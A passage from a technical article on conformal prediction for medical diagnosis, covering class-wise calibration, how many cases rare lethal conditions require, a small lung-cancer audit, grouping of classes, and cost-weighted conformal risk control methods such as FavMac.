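The model gave the earlier patient with chest pain a 3% probability of aortic dissection. Dissection's score is therefore 0.97, above the shared threshold of 0.92, so the patient's prediction set excludes it. Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration patients with confirmed dissections and chooses an error level of 5% for this class. The class threshold is the 95th smallest of their 99 scores. It might be 0.985, because models tend to give rare conditions low probabilities even when they are present. Prediction sets would then include dissection for anyone with a probability of at least 1.5%, including this patient. Muscle strain would have its own threshold, perhaps 0.70, and would be included only at a probability of at least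 30%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that this method gives each class its own guarantee:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = k) ≥ 1 − α_k for every class k.

The proof applies the earlier ranking argument within one class. Suppose the new patient has a dissection. Among the 100 people made up of this patient and the 99 calibration patients with dissections, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is among the first 95 with probability 95%. The places are equally likely because, if all the cases are exchangeable, the cases of one class are also exchangeable among themselves. Shuffling them changes neither the probability of the data nor which cases belong to the class (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

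This argument doesn't depend on how common dissections are. The guarantee for each class therefore survives a change in prevalence, provided that the model's scores for patients with that condition are distributed as before. The hospital can also collect dissections on purpose, for instance from ten years of records, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. The collected cases must resemble future ones. If the records contain mostly obvious dissections, the scores will be too low and the sets will miss too many subtle ones.

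### Choosing a level for each class

Most comparisons of class-wise calibration allow the same error rate for every class. This equalizes coverage across classes but, like pooled calibration, does not account for the fact that some errors are more serious than others. If the allowed rate is 10%, the prediction sets may still omit the true class in one of every ten lethal cases.

Setting the same error level for every class can make the worse error more common. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages and tested it on 1,000, repeating this eight times with α at 5%. With pooled calibration, the prediction sets omitted the true label for 9.06% of spam and 3.64% of genuine email. With class-wise calibration, the figures were 5.15% and 5.10%. Pooled calibration happened to favour genuine email, and equalising coverage removed that advantage even though, as Vovk points out, treating a genuine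 email as spam does much more harm than letting some spam through.

Vovk's solution starts with the error that matters most. The user sets the share of genuine email that the filter may treat as spam, say 0.5%, and the filter calls a message spam only if "email" has a score above the threshold for that level. The guarantee for the email class then limits this error directly. The amount of spam that gets through depends on the quality of the model.

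A hospital could choose its levels in a similar way. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 patients have a lethal condition, that missing it costs 1,000, and that missing a mild condition costs 1. If the sets miss as many cases as the levels allow, the totals are:

| Level for the lethal condition | Level for mild conditions | Lethal cases missed | Mild cases missed | Overall coverage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
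| 10% | 10% | 10 | 990 | 90.0% | 10,990 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 990 | 90.1% | 1,990 |
| 1% | 20% | 1 | 1,980 | 80.2% | 2,980 |

With equal levels, ten patients account for 91% of the total cost. The last row has much lower overall coverage than the first, but its total cost is only about a quarter as high.

These totals ignore false alarms. A stricter level puts the lethal condition on more lists, and most of the extra lists belong to patients who don't have it. Suppose each unnecessary entry costs 1. Going from 10% to 1% prevents nine lethal misses, which are worth 9,000, so it lowers the total cost unless it adds the condition to the lists of more than 9,000 of the 9,900 patients who don't have it. Going from 1% to 0.1% prevents only 0.9 misses on average, so it lowers the total cost only if it adds fewer than 900 unnecessary entries. A good model could probably stay below that number, while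 a poor one might have to list the condition for nearly everyone. The right level therefore depends on the model as well as on the costs.

Doctors and data scientists could also easily misunderstand each other when they agree on a level. α_k is the share of sick patients whose sets omit their condition. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home wants to know the share of patients whose sets omit the condition who are nevertheless sick. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the lethal condition, the level is 10%, and the sets omit the condition for 80% of the patients who don't have it. Then 7,930 patients have sets without the condition, and 10 of them are sick, a risk of 0.13%. That is slightly above the action threshold of 0.1% from the dissection example. The 10% miss rate sounds more alarming than the 0.13% risk, although both describe the same sets.

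With the simplest score, class-wise calibration gives each diagnosis its own probability cutoff. Sadinle and colleagues showed that, if the probabilities are correct, such cutoffs give the smallest sets for any chosen coverage of each class. The lowest-cost set in the chest-pain example also had separate cutoffs, but the cost of omitting each diagnosis determined its cutoff. Class-wise calibration instead sets each cutoff from the chosen coverage level and the calibration scores. A hospital could reproduce the lowest-cost set's cutoffs by choosing suitable levels, but it can't find those levels without knowing the costs.

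### How many cases a class needs

The threshold for a class exists only if ⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − α_k)⌉ is no larger than n_k. Solving (n_k + 1)(1 − α_k) ≤ n_k gives

n_k ≥ 1/α_k − 1,

or ⌈1/α_k⌉ − 1 in whole cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every patient's set includes the label.

| Level for the class | Cases needed for a finite threshold | Patients to label at 1% prevalence, on average | Cases needed to be 95% sure of the coverage |
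|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99,900 | 2,995 |

(The last column comes up again below.)

The third column gives averages, so a random sample of 900 patients will contain fewer than nine cases almost half the time. The hospital would need about 1,300 patients to be 90% sure of having nine. Acute aortic syndrome affects about 0.26% of emergency patients with possible symptoms, according to figures used by Thokala and colleagues. At that rate, a random sample would need around 38,000 patients to include 99 cases on average.

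An infinite threshold keeps the guarantee because every prediction set then includes dissection. But the sets then tell the doctor nothing about whether a patient has dissection, and an automated system that releases only patients whose sets omit the condition can't release anyone. When many classes are rare, the sets also become very large. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports set sizes for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at a coverage target of 90%. Class-wise sets averaged 354 labels with an average of 10 calibration images per class, 23 labels with 20 images, and 4.2 labels with 75. Pooled sets averaged 1.9 labels in all three cases.

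### How far coverage can stray

Nine cases are enough to set a threshold at the 10% level, but not enough to make it accurate. The threshold is then the largest of the nine scores, so coverage of the class will be below 80% if all nine come from the lowest 80% of scores for that class. This has probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. In general, coverage falls below x with probability x⁹. This probability is 0.05 when x is about 0.72, so about one calibration in twenty would produce class coverage below 72%.

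Coverage varies less between calibration sets as they get larger, though the variation shrinks slowly. At the 10% error level, one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 77% with 19 cases, 85% with 99 and 88% with 999.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean coverage over possible calibration sets. Coverage can therefore fall below the target for a particular set without contradicting the guarantee. In the medical experiment by Kladny and colleagues, it often fell well short after calibration on only 10 images. Sets this small are common when each class is calibrated separately. A hospital with 1,000 calibration patients will have about 10 with a condition that affects 1% of them.

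When there are many classes, some will almost certainly have low coverage by chance. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with 10 calibration cases has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. With 1,000 such classes, we would expect about 107 to fall below 80% in any single calibration, even though the sets were already far too large.

For a lethal condition, a hospital might want to be confident about the coverage it actually gets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that, if the cases are independent, the hospital can do this by calibrating at a somewhat stricter level, chosen so that coverage has only, say, a 5% chance of falling below the real target. The last column of the table above shows how many cases this requires. To be 95% sure that the sets include at least 99% of dissections, the hospital needs to calibrate on 299 dissections, about three times as many as it needs for a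 finite threshold.

No sharp boundary separates too few cases from enough. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases, and Ding and colleagues recommend class-wise calibration for unbalanced data only if the rarest class has at least about 100. Both recommendations are for ordinary levels such as 5% or 10%, so a level of 1% or less would require more cases.

### A lung-cancer audit with 28 deaths

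The May 2026 audit by Li and colleagues shows the effect of class-wise calibration when a hospital has too few cases. They took models trained on 420 lung-cancer patients, about 60% of whom died within two years, and applied them to a different group of 211 people. Excluding 67 with incomplete data and 21 whose follow-up ended before two years left 123 patients, 28 of whom died within two years.

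Besides the clinical model described earlier, they tested a radiomics model, which predicted death from measurements that software extracts from medical scans. Both models would tend to overestimate risk in the new group, where fewer people died. The correction shifts every patient's predicted log-odds of death by the same amount, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the share who died.

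They split the 123 patients at random 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to fit the correction, 31 to calibrate the thresholds and 61 to evaluate the results, with α at 10%. They counted every patient the system didn't release as needing review, including those flagged as likely to die.

| Model and method | Patients sent to review | Deaths among released patients, as a share of all deaths | Share of released patients who died |
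|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | none released |
| Clinical, pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Clinical, class-wise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Radiomics, pooled, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| Radiomics, pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| Radiomics, class-wise | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

With a pooled threshold and the corrected clinical model, the system released 39% of the patients who died. In the worst 5% of the splits, it released at least 77% of them. A hospital looking only at reviews and overall coverage might well count the correction as a success, because it cut reviews by more than half and coverage was still 91.0%.

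Class-wise thresholds reduced that 39% to 1.7%, but they also sent almost everyone to review. They released only 4.4% of patients, fewer than 3 of the 61 in a typical evaluation group. Releasing the same share at random would release about 4.4% of those who died, so most of the improvement came from releasing so few patients. For the radiomics model, class-wise calibration released 2.0% of all patients and 1.9% of those who died, which is barely better than choosing at random.

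The correction did not change the class-wise results. It changes the probabilities but not how patients rank by risk, and each class's threshold moves with that class's scores. With a pooled threshold, the correction can change the results, because the threshold is set from the scores of patients who died and patients who survived together. Lowering everyone's predicted risk improves the scores of survivors and worsens the scores of those who died, and survivors' scores largely determine the pooled threshold because most patients survived.

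Li and colleagues use the radiomics model as a control because the correction hardly changed its pooled results. This shows that a correction doesn't always make releases more dangerous. But even without the correction, the radiomics model released 41% of the patients who died. The correction therefore can't be the underlying problem, since a pooled threshold can release many of the patients who most need attention whether or not the probabilities are corrected.

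Li and colleagues attribute the large amount of review that class-wise calibration needed to the shortage of deaths. A threshold at the 10% level needs at least nine deaths, but the 31 calibration patients included only 7.1 on average. In 76.6% of possible splits there were fewer than nine, so every prediction set included death and the system couldn't release anyone.

They tested this by moving patients from the evaluation group to the calibration group. With 61 calibration patients, the chance of having fewer than nine deaths fell to 1%, but the system still sent 85.1% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died. The shortage of deaths therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. With about 14 deaths in the calibration group, the threshold is still cautious and noisy, but the clinical model is also weak. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned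 the higher risk to the one who died only 69% of the time. To release many survivors while catching 90% of deaths, a hospital would need a model that separates the two groups better.

Using more patients for calibration also left only 31 for evaluation, about seven of whom would have died. When an outcome is rare, the few cases available must be split between correcting the probabilities, setting the threshold and checking the result, because using a case twice would make the system look better than it is.

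Li and colleagues acknowledge that their audit covers one small group, assembled retrospectively from patients with complete records. The 200 splits reuse the same 123 people, so they show how much the results depend on the split but don't replace a test at another hospital. The correction also requires known outcomes, which for two-year mortality means waiting two years. Li and colleagues say that the figures don't clinically validate such a system or justify using it unattended.

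### Grouping similar classes

If a class has too few cases, the hospital can pool them with cases from other classes. Ding and colleagues proposed grouping classes that are about equally difficult for the model. They use part of the calibration data to summarise each class's scores by several quantiles, such as the values below which 50%, 60% and 90% of the scores fall. They then group classes with similar summaries using a standard clustering algorithm, and use the rest of the data to set a threshold for each group.

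On ImageNet, with an average of 20 calibration images per class, each class's coverage differed from the 90% target by an average of 3.9 percentage points with grouping, 5.2 with pooled calibration, and 5.4 with class-wise calibration. Prediction sets averaged 2.7 labels with grouping and 23 with class-wise calibration. On a less balanced collection of plant and animal photographs, with an average of 50 images per class, grouping and class-wise calibration came about equally close to the target, but sets averaged 3.7 labels with grouping and 149 with class-wise calibration.

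The method no longer guarantees coverage for each class, only on average within a group. If the share of scores below any given level differs by at most ε between classes in a group, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. But a class with five cases has too few to measure ε well.

Classes with too few cases to group reliably also get the pooled threshold. Ding and colleagues introduce the problem with a system for reading head scans that lists common conditions such as concussion but never a brain haemorrhage. If haemorrhages were rare enough in the calibration data, their method would still give them the pooled threshold and so would not fix this problem.

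In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) used medical knowledge to form the groups. A diagnosis with at least 10 calibration cases gets its own threshold, and a rarer one gets the threshold of a larger group, such as all diseases of the same body system. They tested this on records from intensive-care patients in Boston, predicting the main diagnosis from doctors' admission notes.

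The hardest of their three datasets had 1,054 possible diagnoses. With 1,000 calibration patients, only about 313 of the diagnoses appeared in the calibration data at all, and about 17 had 10 or more cases. At a target of 90%, the results were:

| Method | Average coverage across diagnoses | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.7% | 27.9 |
| Grouped by similar scores | 61.7% | 27.8 |
| Grouped by severity | 64.0% | 33.9 |
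| Grouped by body system | 67.0% | 67.8 |
| Class-wise | 23.7% | 21.4 |

Grouping by similar scores made no difference, since nearly every diagnosis was too rare to group and got the pooled threshold. Grouping by body system helped, but average coverage remained far below 90% and the sets more than doubled in size. A simple method with no guarantee, which corrected the model's probabilities and added diagnoses until their total probability reached 90%, achieved 64.5% coverage with about half as many diagnoses per set.

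Class-wise calibration has very low coverage in this table because Papaioannou and colleagues used a version that never lists a diagnosis without calibration cases. Under the usual convention, every set would list all of these diagnoses, along with any that had fewer than nine cases. Each set would then include roughly a thousand diagnoses and almost never miss the correct one. A hospital should find out which convention its software follows, because that determines whether the rarest diseases are always listed or never listed.

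Grouping by body system can also bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. If dissection shares a threshold with all other circulatory diseases, common heart conditions will largely determine it. Grouping by severity looks more promising when some errors do more harm than others, even though it improved coverage less here. Papaioannou and colleagues had medical professionals rate how life-threatening each diagnosis was on a five-point scale, but used the same 90% target for every group. A hospital could instead set a 99% target for the most dangerous group, which would require only 99 cases across all the diagnoses in that group, not 99 of each. The guarantee would apply to the group as a whole, so coverage could still be low for one of its diagnoses.

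### Adjusting for how common a class is

It is also possible to keep a shared threshold and change the score. In their 2025 paper on rare plant and animal species, Ding and colleagues divide the model's probability for each label by the label's prevalence:

p(y | x) / p(y).

This ratio measures how many times more likely the label is for this case than for an average one. Suppose that among all patients with chest pain, 40% have muscle strain, 20% reflux, 10% angina and 0.3% a dissection. For the patient with chest pain, the ratios are 1.55 for muscle strain, 1.25 for reflux, 1.0 for angina and 10 for dissection. Ranking the labels by this ratio instead of by probability makes dissection the first to enter the set rather than the last.

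Ding and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are correct, including every label whose ratio is above a fixed cutoff maximizes the average coverage across classes for a given average set size. Each class counts equally in the average coverage, however rare it is. The method needs no calibration cases of the rare classes because it estimates prevalence from the training data.

On the collection of 1,081 plant species, the new score reduced the number of species with coverage below 50% from 421 to 180, and the average set grew only from 1.57 species to 2.57. Class-wise calibration left no species below 50%, but its sets contained 780 species on average.

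Ding and colleagues also let the user multiply the ratio by a weight for each class, because a species with a high ratio isn't necessarily important, just as a rare diagnosis isn't necessarily dangerous. They gave 33 threatened plant species up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. As this weight increased, coverage of the threatened species rose, the prediction sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species hardly changed.

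Such weights can make the prediction set reflect costs. If we weight each diagnosis by its prevalence times the cost c_y of omitting it, prevalence cancels out and the rule lists y when c_y p(y | x) is above a cutoff. The lowest-cost set in the chest-pain example follows the same rule, but its cutoff is the cost of one more entry, whereas here calibration sets the cutoff to achieve 90% coverage overall.

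The guarantee is still only marginal, though. The weights make the sets more likely to include a dangerous condition, but they don't guarantee any particular coverage for it. If the model gives most dissections a probability near zero, the sets may still leave them out, even with a large weight.

Ding and colleagues also tried mixing pooled and class-wise thresholds. Putting 99% of the weight on the class-wise thresholds reduced the average prediction set from 780 plant species to 7.6. Mixing is a convenient way to balance coverage of rare classes against set size, but it lowers the guaranteed overall coverage from 90% to 80%. In their experiments, actual coverage stayed close to 90%.

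### Classes with no calibration cases

Some classes have no calibration cases because model training used up the few that existed. In October 2026, Octadion and colleagues proposed predicting thresholds for these classes from the model itself. The last layer of an image classifier stores a list of numbers for each class, and classes with similar numbers are easily confused. Octadion and colleagues used classes with plenty of calibration cases to learn how a class's similarity to other classes relates to the threshold it needs, then used that relationship to predict thresholds for the classes with none.

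The method was tested on 300 ImageNet classes after all their calibration images were deleted. It raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) without making the sets larger on average. None of the eight existing methods tested produced a clear improvement. However, these classes had plenty of training images, so the model had learned them much better than it would learn a truly rare disease. On the collection with 8,142 species, the method found nothing useful and fell back on the pooled threshold.

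The predicted thresholds keep a marginal guarantee only for the kinds of cases used in calibration. For a class with no calibration cases, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions, unless it lists the class every time. The improvement on ImageNet appeared at an error level of 10% but not at 1%, which is closer to what a hospital would want for a lethal condition.

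## Controlling a cost-weighted loss instead of coverage

With class-wise calibration, a hospital has to work out which miss rates suit the harm of each miss. With conformal risk control, the user instead states how bad each omission is and how much average loss is acceptable, and calibration finds prediction sets that stay within that limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a generalisation of conformal prediction.

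### The calibration rule

The method starts with a family of prediction sets that grow as a number λ increases. (This λ is unrelated to the listing penalties that had the same letter earlier.) In classification, for example, raising λ could lower the probability a label needs to get into the set. Each case has a loss, which must never rise when the set grows and can't exceed some maximum B. The user also picks a tolerance τ for the average loss. Calibration then chooses the smallest λ for which

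n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the n calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ τ.

Multiplying through by n + 1 shows that the total calibration loss plus B must be at most (n + 1)τ. The hospital adds up the calibration losses, assumes the new patient will have the worst possible loss, B, and checks that the average over all n + 1 patients is at most τ. If no λ passes, it uses the largest one, which normally means listing every label.

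If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss for the new patient is at most τ. To see why, suppose we could see the new patient's loss and chose the smallest λ that kept the average of all n + 1 losses at or below τ. This λ wouldn't depend on which patient came last, so the new patient would be equally likely to have any of the n + 1 losses, and the expected loss would equal their average, which is at most τ. We can't see the new loss, so the rule uses B instead, which makes the condition harder to meet. The sets are therefore at least as large, and the loss is no higher.

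Ordinary coverage is the special case in which every omission has a loss of 1. B is then 1 and τ is α. For the 19 breathless patients with α at 0.10, the total allowance is 20 × 0.10 = 2. The new patient takes up 1, which leaves room for one miss among the calibration patients. The threshold of 0.80 from the first example allows exactly one miss, because only one patient had a higher score.

### Weighting misses by class

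To make some omissions count for more, give each class k a weight w_k and use the loss

w_Y × 1{Y ∉ C(X)},

which is the weight of the true class if the set omits it and zero otherwise. B is the largest weight.

Suppose a lethal condition has a prevalence of 1% and a weight of 1,000, all other conditions have a weight of 1, and the hospital accepts an average loss of 0.1 per patient. It calibrates on 19,999 patients, about 200 of whom have the lethal condition. Including the new patient, the total allowed loss is 20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000, of which 1,000 is reserved for the new patient. The remaining 1,000 allows the sets to omit the true diagnosis for 1,000 mild cases or one lethal case, but not both. Ordinary calibration at 95% coverage would allow 999 misses of any kind. Of the two predictors with equal coverage but very unequal harm, only the one that misses no lethal cases would meet the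 hospital's tolerance.

The guarantee also limits the miss rate of individual classes. If m_k is the miss rate for class k and π_k its prevalence, the expected loss is the sum of w_k π_k m_k over all classes. No term in the sum is negative, so if the sum is at most τ, each term is too. Therefore

m_k ≤ τ / (w_k π_k).

With every weight at 1, this is the earlier bound of α/π. A weight of 1,000 makes the bound 1,000 times as strict. With invented prevalences and a tolerance of 0.1, the limits look like this:

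| Condition | Prevalence | Weight | Weight × prevalence | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, common | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 11.1% |
| Mild, uncommon | about 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Serious | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Lethal, rare | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Lethal, very rare | 0.005% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 100% |

The conditions share one tolerance, so they can't all reach these limits at once. If the sets missed 1% of the rare lethal cases, they couldn't miss any other cases without exceeding the tolerance.

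The last row is troubling because it shows that the sets can omit a condition every time when w_k π_k is below the tolerance, even if the condition has a weight of 1,000. Under the hospital's own weights, always missing the condition adds only 0.05 per patient to the average loss, about the same as missing 6% of the common mild cases. If the hospital finds this unacceptable, its weights probably leave out something it cares about, and it could give the condition its own limit. The published version of *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) explains how to control several losses with one λ by finding the λ that each loss needs and using the largest.

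### Which labels enter the set first

The guarantee holds for any family of growing sets, but the family determines how long the lists are. If labels enter in order of probability, the weights only affect where the list stops. For the patient with chest pain, muscle strain, reflux and angina would then enter the list before dissection, and the list could include dissection only by including every more probable diagnosis too.

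In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) instead rank labels by weight times probability. They prove that if the probabilities are correct, this order gives the smallest sets on average for a given expected loss. Their example is a brain scan, with a loss of 100 for omitting a stroke and 0.1 for omitting "normal". For the patient with chest pain, weight times probability is the expected cost of omitting each diagnosis, so dissection enters first at 30, followed by angina at 5 and muscle strain at 1.86. The lowest-cost set uses the same order, but in this method calibration picks the cutoff that keeps the average loss within the tolerance.

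A list built this way can leave out the most likely conditions. With a cutoff of 2, the patient's set would be {dissection, angina}, which has only a 13% chance of containing the true diagnosis. A doctor who read it as a list of the most likely conditions would be misled. The hospital could also require 90% coverage by adding a second loss with its own λ, but the lists would get longer.

Bates and colleagues write that a doctor could "safely exclude diagnoses outside the set". This seems reasonable if the probabilities are good and the cutoff is low enough, because every omitted diagnosis then has a small expected loss for that patient. If the probabilities are bad, the guarantee still limits the average loss over all patients, but it doesn't show that excluding a diagnosis is safe for any one of them.

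Their experiment with class weights doesn't show how well this works for a rare, costly class. They gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a random weight between 0 and 1, calibrated on 30,000 images, and chose the labels in each set by probability alone. The average loss stayed under control and the sets were of reasonable size. But the weights were unrelated to how rare or difficult a class was, and in medicine one class's weight may be a thousand times another's.

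### How many cases the weights require

A heavy weight doesn't replace data on the rare class. Even with no misses in the calibration data, B/(n + 1) must be at most τ. With a weight of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the hospital needs n + 1 ≥ 10,000, or at least 9,999 patients. About 100 of them would have the lethal condition, almost the same number that class-wise calibration needs for the same 1% miss rate.

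Suppose the hospital wants a miss rate of at most ε for a class with weight w and prevalence π, and w is the largest weight. The tolerance has to be wπε, so the requirement is

n + 1 ≥ w / (wπε) = 1 / (πε).

The weight cancels because multiplying it by ten makes each miss count ten times as much and also makes the hospital set aside ten times as much for the new patient.

A better calibration rule couldn't avoid this minimum. Suppose a rule returns shorter lists after n patients without a miss, and that in some group of n + 1 patients those shorter lists would miss exactly one, at a cost of B. If the patients arrive in random order, that patient comes last with probability 1/(n + 1), so the expected loss is at least B/(n + 1). This exceeds the tolerance when n is too small. Any rule that guarantees the tolerance for all exchangeable data therefore has to list everything after so few patients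 without a miss.

With exactly 9,999 calibration patients, the lists can't miss any of them, even a mild case, so they will be long. The amount set aside for the new patient still takes up half the tolerance at about 20,000 patients and a tenth at about 100,000.

Conformal risk control usually leaves some of the tolerance unused, though. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, compute how much is left over for each possible completed sample and redistribute it among the cases. The resulting sets keep the same guarantee and are never more cautious than the original rule's. In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the original rule had an average loss of 14.21% with 50 calibration images and a tolerance of 15%. Repeating the correction raised the loss to 14.95% and cut the average set from 10.77 labels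 to 8.92. The improvement is useful for small samples, but it can't remove the minimum of 1/(πε).

With class-wise calibration, the hospital could collect its 100 lethal cases from old records. Risk control can also use such cases if the hospital knows the condition's true prevalence. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the mix of calibration cases differs from the future mix, one can multiply each loss by the future frequency of that type of case divided by its frequency in the calibration set. Suppose half the calibration patients have the lethal condition, compared with 1% in practice. Each lethal miss then counts for 1,000 × 0.01/0.5 = 20, and each mild miss for about 2. B falls to 20, and 199 patients are enough, about 100 of them with the lethal condition.

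This correction assumes that cases of each condition look the same in both groups. It also fails if the hospital's estimate of the prevalence is wrong. If the lethal condition becomes twice as common and the model misses the same share of cases, the condition contributes twice as much to the average loss, but a class-wise guarantee would still hold.

### Control on average and control with high probability

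Conformal risk control's guarantee, like the coverage guarantee, averages over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky calibration set can have an expected loss above τ.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, the method of Bates and colleagues, give a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the average loss on future patients is at most τ. For each λ, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the true average loss, which falls below the true value with probability at most δ. It then picks the smallest λ such that the bound is below τ at that λ and at every larger one.

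This approach needs more data. Bates and colleagues suggest that for losses between 0 and 1, about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for a tolerance of 0.1, and about 10,000 for 0.001. Dividing the hospital's losses by 1,000 to fit this range turns its tolerance of 0.1 into 0.0001, ten times stricter than any in their simulations. Under one of their bounds, the hospital would need about 23,000 calibration patients for δ = 10% and 30,000 for δ = 5%, even if there were no misses among them. About 300 of the 30,000 would be lethal cases, close to the 299 that class-wise calibration needs for the same confidence.

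With more moderate tolerances, the high-probability methods are still more conservative than conformal risk control. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the gap between the average loss and the tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for conformal risk control, but only to 1/√n for the high-probability methods. For a lethal condition, the extra margin may be worth having at a single hospital, because it calibrates only once and its loss could be worse than the average across calibrations. A hospital group that calibrates separately at a hundred sites might be content with a good average.

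### Missed tissue in polyp images

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of polyps, growths in the gut that can turn into cancer. A model gave every pixel a probability of belonging to the polyp, and the prediction set was the group of pixels above a cutoff. The loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the set left out. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a tolerance of 10% and tested on the other 781, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. On average, the sets left out 9.87% of a polyp's pixels, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits.

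The result is very close to the target, but whether this is the right loss to control depends on the harm. A system that outlines nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth has an average loss of 10%, and so does one that misses a tenth of the area of every polyp. The first is presumably much worse, since a doctor who sees most of a polyp will find the rest, while one who sees none of it may leave it in place. The hospital could instead count a loss of 1 whenever the set contains less than half of a polyp, and 0 otherwise. This loss never rises as the set grows, so the same rule can control it.

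### False alarms

The polyp guarantee would also hold if the system marked every pixel of every image. Similarly, a set containing every diagnosis has a weighted loss of zero, so a poor model can meet any tolerance by returning such sets. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ that passes, which keeps the sets from being needlessly large but doesn't guarantee they will be small enough to use.

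If the loss includes a penalty for each listed diagnosis, the proof no longer works, because the loss rises when the set grows without adding the true diagnosis. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to its upper bound, B. They suggest replacing the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that λ or any larger one, which restores the guarantee. With four diagnoses and a penalty of 1 for each entry, however, the full list has a penalty of 4, so the replacement loss is never below 4 and no smaller tolerance is achievable.

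*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by treating calibration as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the average loss exceeds the tolerance. It keeps the settings for which the data reject this hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has an average loss within the tolerance. This guarantee holds even if the loss rises and falls as the setting changes, and the method can require a setting to meet several limits at once.

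A hospital could use this to require both a weighted miss loss of at most 0.1 and an average of at most two wrong diagnoses per list. It might then find that no setting passes, which would mean that the model is too weak to meet both limits or that there are too few data to tell. With only the first limit, the hospital would have received very long lists and no warning.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested two limits, calibrating on 8,000 small photographs. The system could wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and could omit the true label for at most 1% of the images it accepted. With δ at 10%, the method was allowed to break these limits in 10% of trials, and one version did so in exactly 10%.

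A newer approach returns to controlling the average loss. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves that the average loss is at most τ + β, even if the loss can both rise and fall. Here β measures how much the loss grows when calibration excludes the test case. On polyp images, he controlled the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp. With 500 calibration images, he estimated β at about 0.00007, too small to matter. For an image classifier that could decline to answer, β was 0.006, and the uncorrected method fell just short of its 90% accuracy target.

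These corrections are small because no single image had much influence. With a weight of 1,000, one lethal case could change the chosen sets considerably, so β might be much larger. The estimates also come from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves proving their reliability for future work.

### Maximising value under a cost limit

Another option is to put the guarantee on false alarms and then catch as much serious disease as the limit allows. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called FavMac, for patients who can have several conditions at once. One example is a hospital system that looks for diagnoses missing from a patient's record. The value of a set is the total severity of its correct diagnoses, and the cost is the number of wrong ones. The paper uses a severity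 scale on which metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia count for more than 25 times as much as diabetes without complications.

FavMac ranks diagnoses by expected value divided by expected cost and adds them to the set one at a time. For a diagnosis with severity v and probability p, this ratio is vp/(1 − p). If we use the earlier chest-pain costs as severities, dissection scores about 31, angina 5.6, muscle strain 4.9 and reflux 1. FavMac estimates the cost of each set, and calibration finds how high that estimate can go before the average true cost exceeds the limit. Like conformal risk control, the calibration rule counts the new patient at the maximum cost. FavMac then picks the set with the highest expected value among those whose estimated cost is low enough. A second version limits how often a patient's cost exceeds a chosen amount, instead of limiting the average cost.

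Lin and colleagues tested the method on records from intensive-care patients in Boston and on insurance claims, and averaged the results over a range of cost limits. On the hospital records, the average value was 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method, which ranks diagnoses by probability. The values are low partly because most patients had at most one of the conditions. The largest improvement was on the insurance claims with the second kind of limit, from 0.91 to 1.21. The costs stayed close to their limits.

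The choice of cost matters as much as the choice of value. Lin and colleagues also tried weighting each wrong diagnosis by its severity, which makes sense for an insurer if billing a severe condition by mistake is expensive. The ratio is then vp divided by v(1 − p), so severity cancels and the ranking depends on probability alone. Dissection would again rank last for the patient with chest pain.

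FavMac also offers no guarantee about missed disease. If the cost limit is too low to include dissections, the sets can omit every one and still meet the limit.

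## Choosing prediction sets and actions from stated utilities

Conformal risk control and FavMac assign costs to what a prediction set contains or leaves out. But the harm to patients comes from what the doctor does next, so some newer methods start from a full cost matrix, with a cost for every action under every diagnosis. They use it to choose the set, the action or both. Much of this work uses utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

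### Cheaper sets with the same coverage

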